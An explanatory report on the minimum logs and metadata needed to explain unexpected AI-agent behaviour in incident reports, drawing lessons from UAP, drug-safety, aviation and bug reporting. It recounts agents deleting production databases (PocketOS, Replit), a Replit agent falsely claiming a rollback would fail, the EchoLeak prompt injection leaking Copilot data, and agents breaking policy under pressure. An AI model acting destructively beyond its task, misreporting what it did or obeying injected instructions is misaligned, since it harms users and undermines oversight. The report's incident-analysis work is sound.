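# What to Record So That Unexpected AI Behaviour Can Be Explained: Minimum Logs and Metadata for Incident Reports

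## What has to be known before an odd AI output can be explained?

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Users, companies, regulators and people who maintain public databases all write these reports. More of them now involve systems that take actions, such as editing code, reading mail and making purchases, as well as answering questions. Most reports describe what happened, but few include enough information to explain why, because many factors contribute to a single output and almost none of them are visible to someone reading it.

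### How an agent produces an output

A language model takes in text and outputs only a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The rest of what a user encounters comes from the scaffold, the code around the model that builds its prompts, passes on its tool calls and handles its outputs. Developers call the model and scaffold together an agent when they can carry out tasks on their own. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

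The scaffold first assembles a prompt. This includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's input. Codex adds definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox (the limits on files and network access), any instructions from the user's configuration files, and the current folder. The user's typed input comes after these. OpenAI's server also writes the system message and sets the order of the first few items, so neither the user nor the scaffold controls all the text that reaches the model.

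The model then generates its output one token at a time. At each step, the serving software computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens and uses them to draw one at random, usually from the most likely candidates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 as a typical cut-off, meaning that the software considers only the top tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.99. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different outputs.

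If the output is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a request for a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, the scaffold executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn, and each result (a web page, an email, the contents of a file) can affect everything the model produces afterwards. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so late in a long run the model may be working from different text than the user sees on screen.

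Safeguards include input filters, output classifiers and requests for the user's approval, but they may cover only part of the system. The Codex sandbox, for instance, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Incidents, hazards and runs

Many others borrow the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD definition of an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal protections, or property, communities and the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

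Unexpected behaviour is any output or action that departs from what the developer, deployer or user had reason to expect, whether or not it caused harm. An agent that deletes an empty folder nobody mentioned has probably harmed no one, but the same fault could later cause it to delete a folder containing important files.

A run is one execution of an AI system on one task or conversation, from first input to final output. Its transcript is the ordered record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The run record consists of the transcript and metadata on the configuration and environment. An investigator can use the run record to attempt a rerun, which starts from the beginning under the recorded conditions and may turn out differently. The investigator can also attempt a replay by giving the model the transcript up to a chosen point, such as the step just before a deletion,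 and sampling what follows.

### Counting events, assigning responsibility, finding causes

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists many reasons to collect incident reports, including preventing repeats, surfacing new risks, evaluating safety measures and pricing insurance. When deciding what to record, it helps to separate three aims: counting events, assigning responsibility and finding causes. One well-documented case shows how much the data needed for each aim differs.

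In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives the industries, the affected parties, the types of harm and the length of the outage (30 hours). These details are enough for counting incidents, but the entry has no transcript, prompt or configuration, so nobody could work out from it why the agent deleted the database. The reporting framework by Perset and colleagues is also better suited to counting incidents than to explaining them. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, including title, severity and harm type, while the system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the event are optional. This is a reasonable choice for policymakers who want to compare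 countries, and Perset and colleagues acknowledge that information about causes may need further guidelines.

Responsibility for an incident depends on who controlled what and who ought to have known better. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model: the hosting company, Railway, let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes much of this. The token gave access to the whole account, a narrower kind existed, and Railway's own design did not make the right choice obvious. But he stresses that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. These statements could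 be very useful to a court or an insurer, but much less so to an engineer who wants to know what in the model's input led to that call and how often it would happen again.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) offer the closest thing to a worked-out method for finding causes. They sort possible causes into system, contextual and cognitive factors, and treat each as a hypothesis that needs particular information to test it. They note that existing public databases lack the key activity logs, system details and information about tools. From here on, "minimum record" means the minimum record needed to find causes.

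### The deleted backup folder

In this invented case, a coding agent working on a customer's project deletes the customer's backup folder. The customer sends the developer the date and a screenshot of the agent's final message, in which the agent states that it has removed the folder. The developer receives no other information. NASA's panel on unidentified anomalous phenomena was in much the same position with many sightings.

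At least eight explanations fit a screenshot and a date.

| Explanation | The piece of data that would single it out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Identifier of the model snapshot that served the run | Restore the earlier snapshot or retrain |
| Changed prompt | Full text of the system prompt as sent | Revert the wording |
| Malicious text in a file | Verbatim contents of what the agent opened before the deletion | Filter untrusted input |
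| Serving fault | Identifier of the server and software build that handled the request | Repair the routing or serving code |
| Ambiguous request | The user's exact words | Have the agent ask before it deletes |
| Faulty tool | The tool's own log of what it executed, to set against the model's call | Fix the tool |
| Rare sampling outcome | Share of replays, from the step before the deletion, that end in deletion | Limit permissions and require confirmation for every deletion |
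| Mistaken or false report | The storage system's log for the folder | Correct the report, or the display that misled the customer |

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial alone. A month later, a modified system prompt caused xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The two events look similar from outside, because in both a familiar product starts to behave differently for many people at once. But a developer can reverse a prompt change like xAI's by editing text, whereas it has to replace the model to reverse an update like OpenAI's.

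Malicious text leaves even fewer visible signs. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data without any action by the user. A comment buried in a project file could cause the deletion in the same way, and a screenshot of the agent's closing message would look no different.

Serving faults, the least familiar of the eight, occur when the weights and prompt are correct but the system running the model is not. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three such faults at once. One sent requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes excluded the most likely token, so a prompt that worked on one request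 could fail on the next. To the user, this would look the same as a rare sampling outcome. Recording the server's identifier helps distinguish the two because faults tend to cluster on particular servers. Anthropic's misrouted users, for example, tended to reach the wrong servers again with their follow-up messages.

The sampling explanation is also unusual because no data from the original run can establish it. Someone has to replay the run many times, which is possible only if the other fields needed to recreate the conditions were recorded.

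A tool can contribute to an incident by malfunctioning (the model asks to delete one folder and the tool deletes another) or through a design that turns a small error into a large one. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately and permanently, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. An investigator can use the tool's log to tell whether the tool malfunctioned or received a bad call, but needs the user's words to tell whether a bad call was due to the model or a loosely worded request.

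The last row is the easiest to forget. The OECD entry lists all of PocketOS's backups as deleted, yet Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database with all the customer's data. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Agents' own reports of what happened are also unreliable. Fortune (2025) covered a case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he got the data back anyway. Somebody therefore still has to check the folder, because the closing message in the customer's screenshot is only a claim about it.

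### A test for what to record

Investigators could always want one more field, so the minimum record needs a limit. The table suggests basing that limit on remedies. A field belongs in the record if, without it, investigators cannot tell apart two explanations that call for different remedies. Ezell and colleagues similarly want analysts to use their categories to find corrective action, not as an end in themselves.

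The model snapshot helps distinguish between the eight explanations, because without it a change of weights and a change of prompt can look the same. The customer's industry is useful for counting incidents, but it doesn't help tell any of the explanations apart.

The date the customer supplied seems to help, since the developer can look up what it changed around that time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, shows how much a developer can learn from the date. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had complained for weeks that it had got worse. The company found three separate changes. On 4 March it had lowered the default for how long the model reasons. On 26 March it had introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it had added a line to the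 system prompt that capped the length of replies. Each change affected different users over different weeks, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

A complaint dated 1 April could stem from either the lower setting or the bug, because both were live that day. Investigators need to know which, since the remedy for the setting is to restore a default and the bug needs a code fix. They could tell the two apart from the reasoning setting in force and the exact text sent to the model, so both fields pass the test. The date is more useful for a complaint from 18 April, because by then the company had restored the default and fixed the bug, though only a software version number would show whether this user had the fix.

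Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause of the bug, partly because its staff were using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). Meanwhile, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she claimed, but it is consistent with the symptoms she reported. The session files let her demonstrate a change in behaviour that would not have been visible from dated complaints alone.

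"Remedy" in the test has to mean a change that removes the cause. Railway responded to the PocketOS incident by making every deletion reversible for 48 hours, which would have rescued the invented customer under nearly all of the eight explanations. If that counted as a remedy, the test would seem to require no fields. But reversible deletion deals with this harm and leaves the cause in place. If the cause was malicious text in a file, the next such text may lead the agent to send the backups to a stranger, which can't be undone. The test also has to include changes open to anyone involved, because a customer may respond to all eight explanations by keeping a spare copy elsewhere, while the developer faces several quite different repairs.

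More than one explanation can apply to the same incident. PocketOS lost its database because of how an agent interpreted its task, a token with overly broad permissions, and a deletion that could not be undone. The test still works on each pair of explanations, because the investigator asks whether each contributing factor was present. It can also require finer distinctions than those in the table. From the public evidence about EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Clearer marking of untrusted text might fix the first problem without helping with the second. The chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, could help investigators decide between the two, although it does not always match the reasoning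 that produced the output.

A harder limit is that the test depends on the list of eight explanations, and somebody will eventually meet a case that none of them covers. This matters less if the explanations are broad. Hardly anyone would have listed "the compiler mishandles an approximate sorting step" in advance, but a record of which server and which build handled each request would still have pointed towards the serving layer.

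## What have other fields learned from anomaly reports they could not resolve?

Pilots report lights they cannot identify, doctors report illnesses that a drug may have caused, and software users report crashes. Investigators in all these fields have many reports they could not explain, and some have worked out in useful detail what the reports lacked.

### Sightings without the data to explain them

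In June 2022 NASA set up a panel of 16 outside experts to advise it on unidentified anomalous phenomena, the US government's term for UFOs. NASA's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Independent Study Team Report*, published in September 2023, answers eight questions, mostly about which data exist, which to collect and how to analyse them. The panel did not review past sightings (NASA, 2023), and it used only unclassified data. Popular Science's *UFO data is honestly a mess, NASA panel says* reports that the chair, the astrophysicist David Spergel, told a public meeting that the panel's job was to give NASA a roadmap, not to settle what the objects were. Its findings are therefore the judgement of experienced scientists, illustrated with a handful of cases, and include no statistics on how often a given kind of data would have explained a sighting.

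The panel said that poor sensor calibration, too few measurements, missing sensor metadata and a lack of baseline data hold back the analysis.

Calibration means checking an instrument against known cases so that its users can state and correct its errors. Most sightings come from instruments that weren't designed to record them, so their errors with small, distant, fast-moving objects are often unknown. The panel wanted researchers to have error rates measured in a laboratory, along with models of how sunlight and moonlight scatter inside a camera and produce "ghost" images. By checking calibration and metadata, analysts found that the sensor itself had produced several apparent objects. An MQ-9 military drone over South Asia filmed an object that seemed to leave a wake in the air. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates sightings, judged that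 the object was probably a commercial aircraft. The wake was probably an effect of video compression, which discards detail to make a file smaller.

A single camera usually can't show whether an object is small and close or large and far away. Without the distance, nobody can work out the speed, and the panel considered distance the key to checking any claim of extraordinary speed or acceleration. It recommended using several sensors at once to capture motion, shape, colour and sound, and suggested a phone app so that analysts could triangulate an object's position from several witnesses' recordings. Another MQ-9 filmed what looked like a silver orb in the Middle East, and that object remains unidentified because there is so little data on it.

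Sensor metadata includes the type of sensor, its location, temperature and exposure settings, and the time of the recording. The Navy video "GoFast" shows why these details can matter. In the infrared footage, a small object appears to skim the ocean at great speed. The display also showed the camera's angles, the range to the target, the time, and the aircraft's altitude and airspeed. The panel used these numbers to calculate that the object was at 13,000 feet, 4.2 miles from the ocean behind it. It moved about 390 metres in 22 seconds, or 40 miles per hour, a typical wind speed at that height. The object seemed fast at least partly because the aircraft carrying the camera was travelling at about 435 miles per hour. The panel could not have estimated the object's speed from the picture alone. Its estimate is still uncertain because it did not correct for the wind's effect on the aircraft.

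The missing baseline data covers everything ordinary in the sky. The panel compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where searchers can either describe the needle precisely and look for a match or describe the hay so well that anything else stands out. Nobody has a consistent description of these phenomena, so only the second method is practical. It requires good records of balloon launches, drones and aircraft, and of how each appears on a given sensor. AARO had already begun to study how balloons and glints of sunlight appear on military sensors, and the panel considered this work essential before any search for anomalies.

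The panel also concluded that the quality of the data limited the analysis more than the available techniques did. Machine learning could help to find rare events, but only in well-characterised data, and the panel thought that inventing entirely new methods would probably waste resources. This is good advice for AI incidents too, because a developer who receives a screenshot of a deleted folder gains little from a better way of analysing screenshots.

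The NASA panel's solved cases can't prove that better records would have explained the other sightings, because analysts can only solve sightings for which enough data exists. The panel's underlying principle, that data should be able to rule out specific explanations, is easier to defend and is close to the previous section's test based on remedies.

### A valid report can still be nearly useless

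Drug regulators have had to decide exactly how little information a report can contain and still count. The current international standard is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. A valid report needs four elements:

- at least one adverse event, or another observation such as an overdose or a medication error
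- at least one medicine that the reporter suspects
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

If one of the four elements is missing, the company does not submit the report, but it has to make a proper effort to obtain what is missing. The four elements make it likely that something happened to a real person and give investigators someone to contact with questions, but they aren't enough to tell whether the drug was responsible.

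In *vigiGrade*, Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013) of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden proposed a score for how complete a report is. The centre runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected drug reactions. The score covers ten items and applies a penalty for each one that is missing.

| Missing item | Penalty for each |
|---|---|
| Time from starting the drug to the reaction | 50% |
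| Reason for taking the drug; outcome; patient's sex; patient's age | 30% |
| Dose; country; reporter's occupation; type of report; free-text comments | 10% |

Three medically trained experts agreed on the penalties. They assigned 50% to information without which nobody could reliably judge the cause, 30% to information without which this would be very difficult, and 10% to information that is merely helpful. The completeness score, C, is

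C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀)

where each P is the penalty for one item, or zero if the report contains it. Scores run from 0.07, when everything is missing, to 1. Imprecise answers incur smaller penalties: giving only an age group, for example, costs 10%. If a report lists several suspect drugs or reactions, the score is the average over all the pairs.

Suppose a doctor reports that a woman developed a rash after taking an antibiotic. The report has an event, a drug, a patient and a reporter, so it is probably valid. It also shows the patient's sex, the country, the doctor's occupation and the type of report. But it lacks the time to onset, the reason for treatment, the outcome, the age, the dose and any comments, so its score is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.14. If the doctor adds the woman's age, the infection being treated and her recovery, the score rises to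 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.405. If the doctor then adds the dates when she started the drug and the rash appeared, the score doubles to 0.81.

Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8, so those two dates would be enough for this one to qualify. Only 13% of the 3.3 million reports that entered VigiBase between January 2007 and January 2012 were well documented, and the median score was 0.41, almost exactly that of the doctor's second version. Later studies give similar results. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* puts the share at 11.3% for that country's 2017 reports. In *Vigi4Eudra-score*, Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2026) adapted the score to the European database and found averages between 0.41 and 0.59 in four sets of reports.

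The score measures how much information a report contains, regardless of whether that information implicates the drug. A report gets full credit for including the time to onset even if the timing makes the drug an unlikely cause. This is a sensible rule to copy for AI incidents, because a developer might otherwise treat a record as complete once it supports their favoured explanation.

Longer forms did not solve the problem. The newer international format has room for everything an assessor might want, yet only 11% of the reports that used it were well documented, compared with 22% of those in the older, simpler one. The share of well-documented reports has also fallen, from about 25% before 1980 to 13%. Bergvall and colleagues wondered whether tight reporting deadlines had harmed quality, and noted that the decline seemed to coincide with compulsory reporting by companies and the longer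 format, but they tested neither idea.

Asking for the few items that matter and following up on any that are missing does seem to help. Italy had the highest share of well-documented reports, 65%, with a largely paper-based system in which regional centres contacted doctors and patients to learn more. Only 4% of consumer reports worldwide were well documented, but more than 60% of consumer reports in Denmark were. The Danish authority had an online form that was easy to use and focused on the key information. So members of the public can write good reports about technical matters if the form is well designed.

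Scoring every report also exposed faults in the reporting system. In 2011 the average score of American reports dropped from 0.45 to 0.30 because the US Food and Drug Administration's reports had begun to use the wrong code for the unit of age, so VigiBase treated every patient's age as missing. Italian reports had arrived without any outcomes until the authorities resubmitted them all. In both cases the information probably existed but was lost in transmission. A developer could easily lose data the same way if, for example, a software update renamed the field that holds the model's version.

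Some evidence suggests that more complete reports help people find causes. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which reports with at least a possible causal link scored higher for completeness than reports that assessors had called "not assessable". This is partly circular, because assessors use that label when a report lacks information, but it does suggest that the ten items are roughly the right ones. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre now uses the score, among other inputs, to rank possible safety problems for attention.

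The main limitation of the automatic score is that a complete report can still be wrong. If a doctor enters the wrong date, the report scores as high as it would with the right one. The score also ignores a date that appears only in the free text, although a human reader would find it.

### Deciding in advance how finely to measure

A drug report depends on what somebody remembers and writes down afterwards. Aviation also uses flight recorders, which collect data before anyone knows there will be an accident. The rules for US airliners, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012), list dozens of parameters. For most of them, the rules specify the range of values the recorder must cover, how accurate the values must be, how often the recorder must sample them and the smallest difference it must be able to show.

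| Parameter | Range | Accuracy | Sampling interval | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure altitude | −1,000 feet to 5,000 feet above the aircraft's certified maximum | ±100 to ±700 feet | 1 second | 5 to 35 feet |
| Heading | 0–360° | ±2° | 1 second | 0.5° |
| Vertical acceleration | −3g to +6g | ±1% of maximum range, excluding a fixed error of ±5% | 0.125 seconds | 0.004g |
| Fuel in the trim tank | Full range | ±5% | 64 seconds | 1% of full range |

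The altitude range extends beyond the height at which the aircraft is allowed to fly, since an accident may well take it outside its normal limits. The recorder samples acceleration eight times a second but the fuel in the trim tank only about once a minute, presumably because acceleration can change much faster. If the crew can switch between true and magnetic north, the recorder must also record which they had selected, because the heading could otherwise mislead an investigator. All the data must line up to within one second. The eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 135*, from the rules for smaller commercial operators, still had the same four columns in June 2026.

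The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) describes two accidents involving Boeing 737s. Both aircraft had working recorders, but neither recorded enough about the aircraft's motion and the position of its control surfaces (the moving parts, such as the rudder, that steer it). At the time, the National Transportation Safety Board could not determine a probable cause for either accident. It asked the FAA to require recorders to capture more parameters, and the final rule required up to 88 for newly built aircraft.

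Manufacturers objected to several of the additions, with arguments much like those an AI developer might make about logs. One company argued that aircraft didn't need to record sideways acceleration directly because investigators could work it out from other data. Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, wanted permission to record either the pilot's control inputs or the movement of the control surfaces, arguing that one could be derived from the other. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected both arguments. The safety board had used derived data before and found that it could involve too many variables to support a finding of probable cause.

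Embraer's proposal would have hidden the cases in which the pilot moved the controls one way and the aircraft did something else. An AI agent can be measured at the same two points. The model's request to delete a folder corresponds to the pilot's input, and the tool's log of what it deleted corresponds to the movement of the rudder. A developer that stores only the request has to assume that the tool worked.

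The FAA also tightened the resolution for acceleration from 0.01g to 0.004g. A consultant had pointed out that investigators need to see very small movements, such as an aircraft bouncing over runway joints, as well as signs of structural breakup and explosions. The nearest equivalent in an AI run is the difference between the full text of a file the agent read and a one-line summary of it. The summary might give the file's subject but omit the sentence that led to the deletion.

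Sampling intervals matter for agents too. Recording only the input at the start of each session would not have shown the Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning, because it took effect only after a session had been idle for over an hour. Aviation's one-second rule for aligning data in time might also be too loose for agents. PocketOS lost its database and apparently its backups in nine seconds, and an investigator of such a case may need to know the exact order of several calls within one second.

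Recording all this was expensive. ATR, a maker of turboprop aircraft, put the cost of its design changes at $100,000 per aircraft, and the FAA admitted that the safety benefit might not appear immediately. Even so, it decided to require every parameter that airlines could collect cost-effectively. This rule is broader than the test based on remedies, which would leave out a field that doesn't help distinguish between known explanations. The broader rule makes more sense when nobody can repeat the event. Investigators cannot rerun a crash with better sensors, so the recorder has to capture data that might answer questions nobody has thought of yet.

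### Why report counts do not give rates

Flight recorders cover known accidents, but aviation relies on people to report smaller problems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with FAA funding, takes reports of close calls, hazards and rule violations from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, which makes people more willing to describe their own mistakes. According to NASA, the system had received more than 1.94 million reports in 47 years and was getting about 100,000 a year.

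These figures don't measure how dangerous flying is. The total averages roughly 41,000 reports a year over the life of the system, and the recent figure is more than double that. The increase could mean that dangerous events have become more common, that there are more flights, or that more people know about the system and trust it. To calculate the rate of dangerous events, an analyst would need to know what share of them people report and how many flights there were. A voluntary system cannot supply that share because it has no record of the events people don't report.

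The US Department of Defense received 263 reports of military sightings in the 17 years before March 2021 and 247 in the next year and a half, about a tenfold increase in the monthly rate. The Department had begun to encourage aviators to report what they saw, and US intelligence officials attributed the increase partly to reduced stigma and partly to a better understanding of the possible threat. The increase need not mean that unusual events had become more common. Spergel believed that many events still went unreported, and he told the meeting covered by Popular Science that commercial pilots in particular were very reluctant to come forward.

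Drug databases have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, compared four of them, the largest with 42.4 million reports. Consumers submitted 53.4% of the reports in the main American database but only 7.4% in the Japanese one, where doctors submitted 70.5%. Panajotovikj and Mestres stress that such differences reflect how each system collects reports and shouldn't be taken as differences in medicine or disease. Analysts can compare how often a reaction is reported for one drug and for others, but this only flags a pattern for further study.

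User complaints about deleted folders therefore cannot show how often an AI agent deletes folders. They may not even show whether the problem is getting worse, because a popular post about one deletion could prompt hundreds of people to report old ones. The developer is in a much better position than an airline regulator to calculate the rate, because it can count all the runs in which the agent had permission to delete something. But it can only do this if it also records the runs in which nothing went wrong.

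Voluntary reports are still valuable for learning that a problem exists. A single detailed account of a near miss can reveal a hazard nobody had considered, however common or rare it is. The PocketOS deletion, for example, drew attention to access tokens with very broad permissions long before anyone could estimate how many companies used them.

### The most useful details are the hardest to supply

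Software is the closest of these fields to AI, and its developers have relied on user reports for decades. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg et al., 2008) surveyed developers and users of three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. Most developers found three things helpful: steps to reproduce the problem, stack traces (lists of the functions running when the program failed) and test cases (small examples that trigger the fault). Users found these the hardest to provide.

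Users leave out stack traces and steps to reproduce a fault because these are hard to provide, not because users are lazy. Somebody whose program has just crashed may be able to describe what was on the screen well, but a stack trace exists inside the program, and finding reliable steps to reproduce the fault can take hours. In response, Bettenburg and colleagues built a prototype called CUEZILLA and trained it on 289 bug reports that developers had rated. It estimated the quality of a new report and suggested what the user could add. CUEZILLA is much like the vigiGrade score, except that it could give advice while the reporter was still there to act on it.

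Users of AI agents are in an even worse position. The customer with the deleted folder can supply the date, the screenshot and perhaps the original request. The system prompt, the model snapshot and the exact text sent to the model are unavailable to them, or at least hidden in files that most people would never open. It would make more sense for the product to attach these items automatically when someone reports a problem, after showing the customer what it will send. The form could then ask the customer for what only they can know, such as what they expected the agent to do.

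Steps to reproduce are also less useful for an AI agent than for ordinary software. If a spreadsheet program crashes whenever someone sorts an empty column, a developer can follow the steps once and see the crash. An agent given the same request in the same folder may delete the backup on one attempt and leave it alone on the next twenty. A developer who tries the steps once and sees nothing wrong has learned very little and shouldn't close the report on that basis.

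### How far the lessons carry over to AI

AI investigators have an advantage over nearly everyone else discussed here because they can replay an incident. A sighting happens only once. In medicine, a doctor can sometimes stop a drug to see whether the reaction goes away, but this is often impossible. Bergvall and colleagues left such tests out of their score partly because nobody can withdraw a vaccine that a patient has already received. With an AI agent, an investigator can replay the run many times from the step before the deletion, with and without the suspicious comment in the project file, and compare the results.

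Investigators of AI incidents can also measure much more from inside the system. The panel on anomalous phenomena had to reconstruct an object's speed from numbers that happened to appear on a cockpit display. An AI agent's scaffold already handles every file the agent opens and every tool result returned to the model, and it can store exact copies without a camera's sensor noise. Calibration is therefore less of a problem for the transcript, but it is still a problem for the programs that check transcripts for signs that something has gone wrong.

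Both advantages depend on who is investigating. The developer of a hosted model can load the same snapshot and inspect the servers, but a customer cannot, and may be unable to see the whole prompt. Even the developer can only repeat what it has recorded. If the agent read a web page that has since changed, it will see a different page when rerun. Staff may also test a different build from the one the customer used, as happened with the Claude Code bug. Developers therefore need to record an AI system's configuration carefully even if they can rerun it.

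AI systems also change far more quickly than aircraft or medicines. A drug's name is usually enough to identify it in a report, because packets of an approved medicine should be much alike. An AI product can change while keeping its name, as Claude Code did through the three changes Anthropic made in the spring of 2026. A report naming only "Claude Code" would satisfy something like the regulators' requirement for a suspect product, but it would not show which combination of model, prompt and software the user had.

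Rapid change can also make baselines out of date. Once AARO knows what a balloon looks like to a particular infrared camera, that knowledge should stay useful for as long as the camera is in service. By contrast, a developer's measurement of how often its agent deletes files may become inaccurate the next time the developer edits the system prompt. The lesson about studying normal behaviour first still applies, but developers have to repeat the work after each significant change and record which version each baseline applies to.

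Other fields rarely have to investigate a system that can alter the evidence, so they offer the least help with this problem. An agent that can write to the disk where its log is stored can overwrite or delete that log, even without trying to conceal anything. If a user asks it to free up space, for example, it may delete the log because it is one of the larger files in the folder. The agent's own account of its actions is also evidence, and it can be wrong, as it was in the Replit case. Aviation points towards a solution, because a flight recorder takes readings of the control surfaces as well as the pilot's controls. For an agent, the equivalent is a second log, kept by the storage system or the tool provider where the agent has no permission to change it.

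## What should the record of a single run contain?

The shortest record of a run gives only the outcome, such as whether the agent completed the task or whether the folder is still there. Most tests of AI agents report only the share of tasks an agent passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such results can mislead even when accurate. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of a project.

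### What pass rates hid in an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent does the job of an airline's customer service. A second model plays the customer. The agent has to look up and change bookings in a database while following a written policy. The researchers compared 13 models using a measure called pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed on all of five attempts at a task:

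pass^5 = the average, over all tasks, of C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5)

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores zero for that task.

The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed, especially those on which the more capable models did relatively worse. They gave two language models the prompts, logs and official answers, and asked whether each failed run should have counted as correct. Then they checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the official answer was inconsistent with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. One tool that should have upgraded a passenger's cabin changed only the price. Without the flawed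 tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Some of this rise was inevitable, because removing tasks that nearly every agent fails will raise any average, and the two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. The specific fault in each task is better evidence that the tasks were flawed. So is the overlap with the work of a team at Amazon, which had separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of these.

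Several of these flaws, including an ambiguous request and a faulty tool, could also explain the deleted backup folder. Anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed the model for all of these flaws.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with roughly equal pass^5 scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy, GPT-4 Turbo broke it about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a company choosing between the two models would want to know about a gap that large.

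### The transcript, step by step

The record should start with the prompt as the model received it, after the scaffold has assembled it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that its parts come from different places and can be hard to reassemble later. The parts can also conflict. In one evaluation, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. An investigator with only one of these prompts could not have found the conflict.

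The record of a run should include the prompt from every call to the model. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning, for example, would have been visible only in later prompts. Storing every prompt in full is wasteful, because each one repeats most of the one before. If an agent makes 200 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts add up to 20.1 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. Logging software can avoid this by storing each message once and referring back to it. *Log Files*, the logging guide for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, reports that this method, together with better compression, made typical logs of agent tests about ten times smaller.

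The record should include the exact text of every file, email and web page that reached the model. A link or screenshot isn't enough, because the page may later change or disappear, and a screenshot may not show hidden instructions. If the scaffold converts a page to plain text or shortens it first, the record should contain the version the model received.

For each tool call, the record should give the tool's name and all the arguments the model supplied, such as a path or an amount of money. In some runs that Kirgis and colleagues describe, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. The record of a correct refund would show the same tool name, so an investigator needs the amount.

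Next, the record should contain the tool's result, including any error. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but sometimes hits a request limit and gives generic advice instead. The advice looks like poor judgement until someone finds the error message. They also describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. To diagnose that failure, an investigator needs both what the tool returned and what the scaffold passed on to the agent. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For the backup folder, this would mean a list of the folder's files just before the deletion.

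The record should include decisions made in the scaffold, such as which inputs a filter blocked, which outputs a classifier flagged and which tool calls a person approved. In Inspect, a reviewer can approve, reject, modify or escalate a tool call, or stop the run. If the reviewer modifies the call, the tool executes something the model didn't request. An investigator who has only the model's version may wrongly blame the tool.

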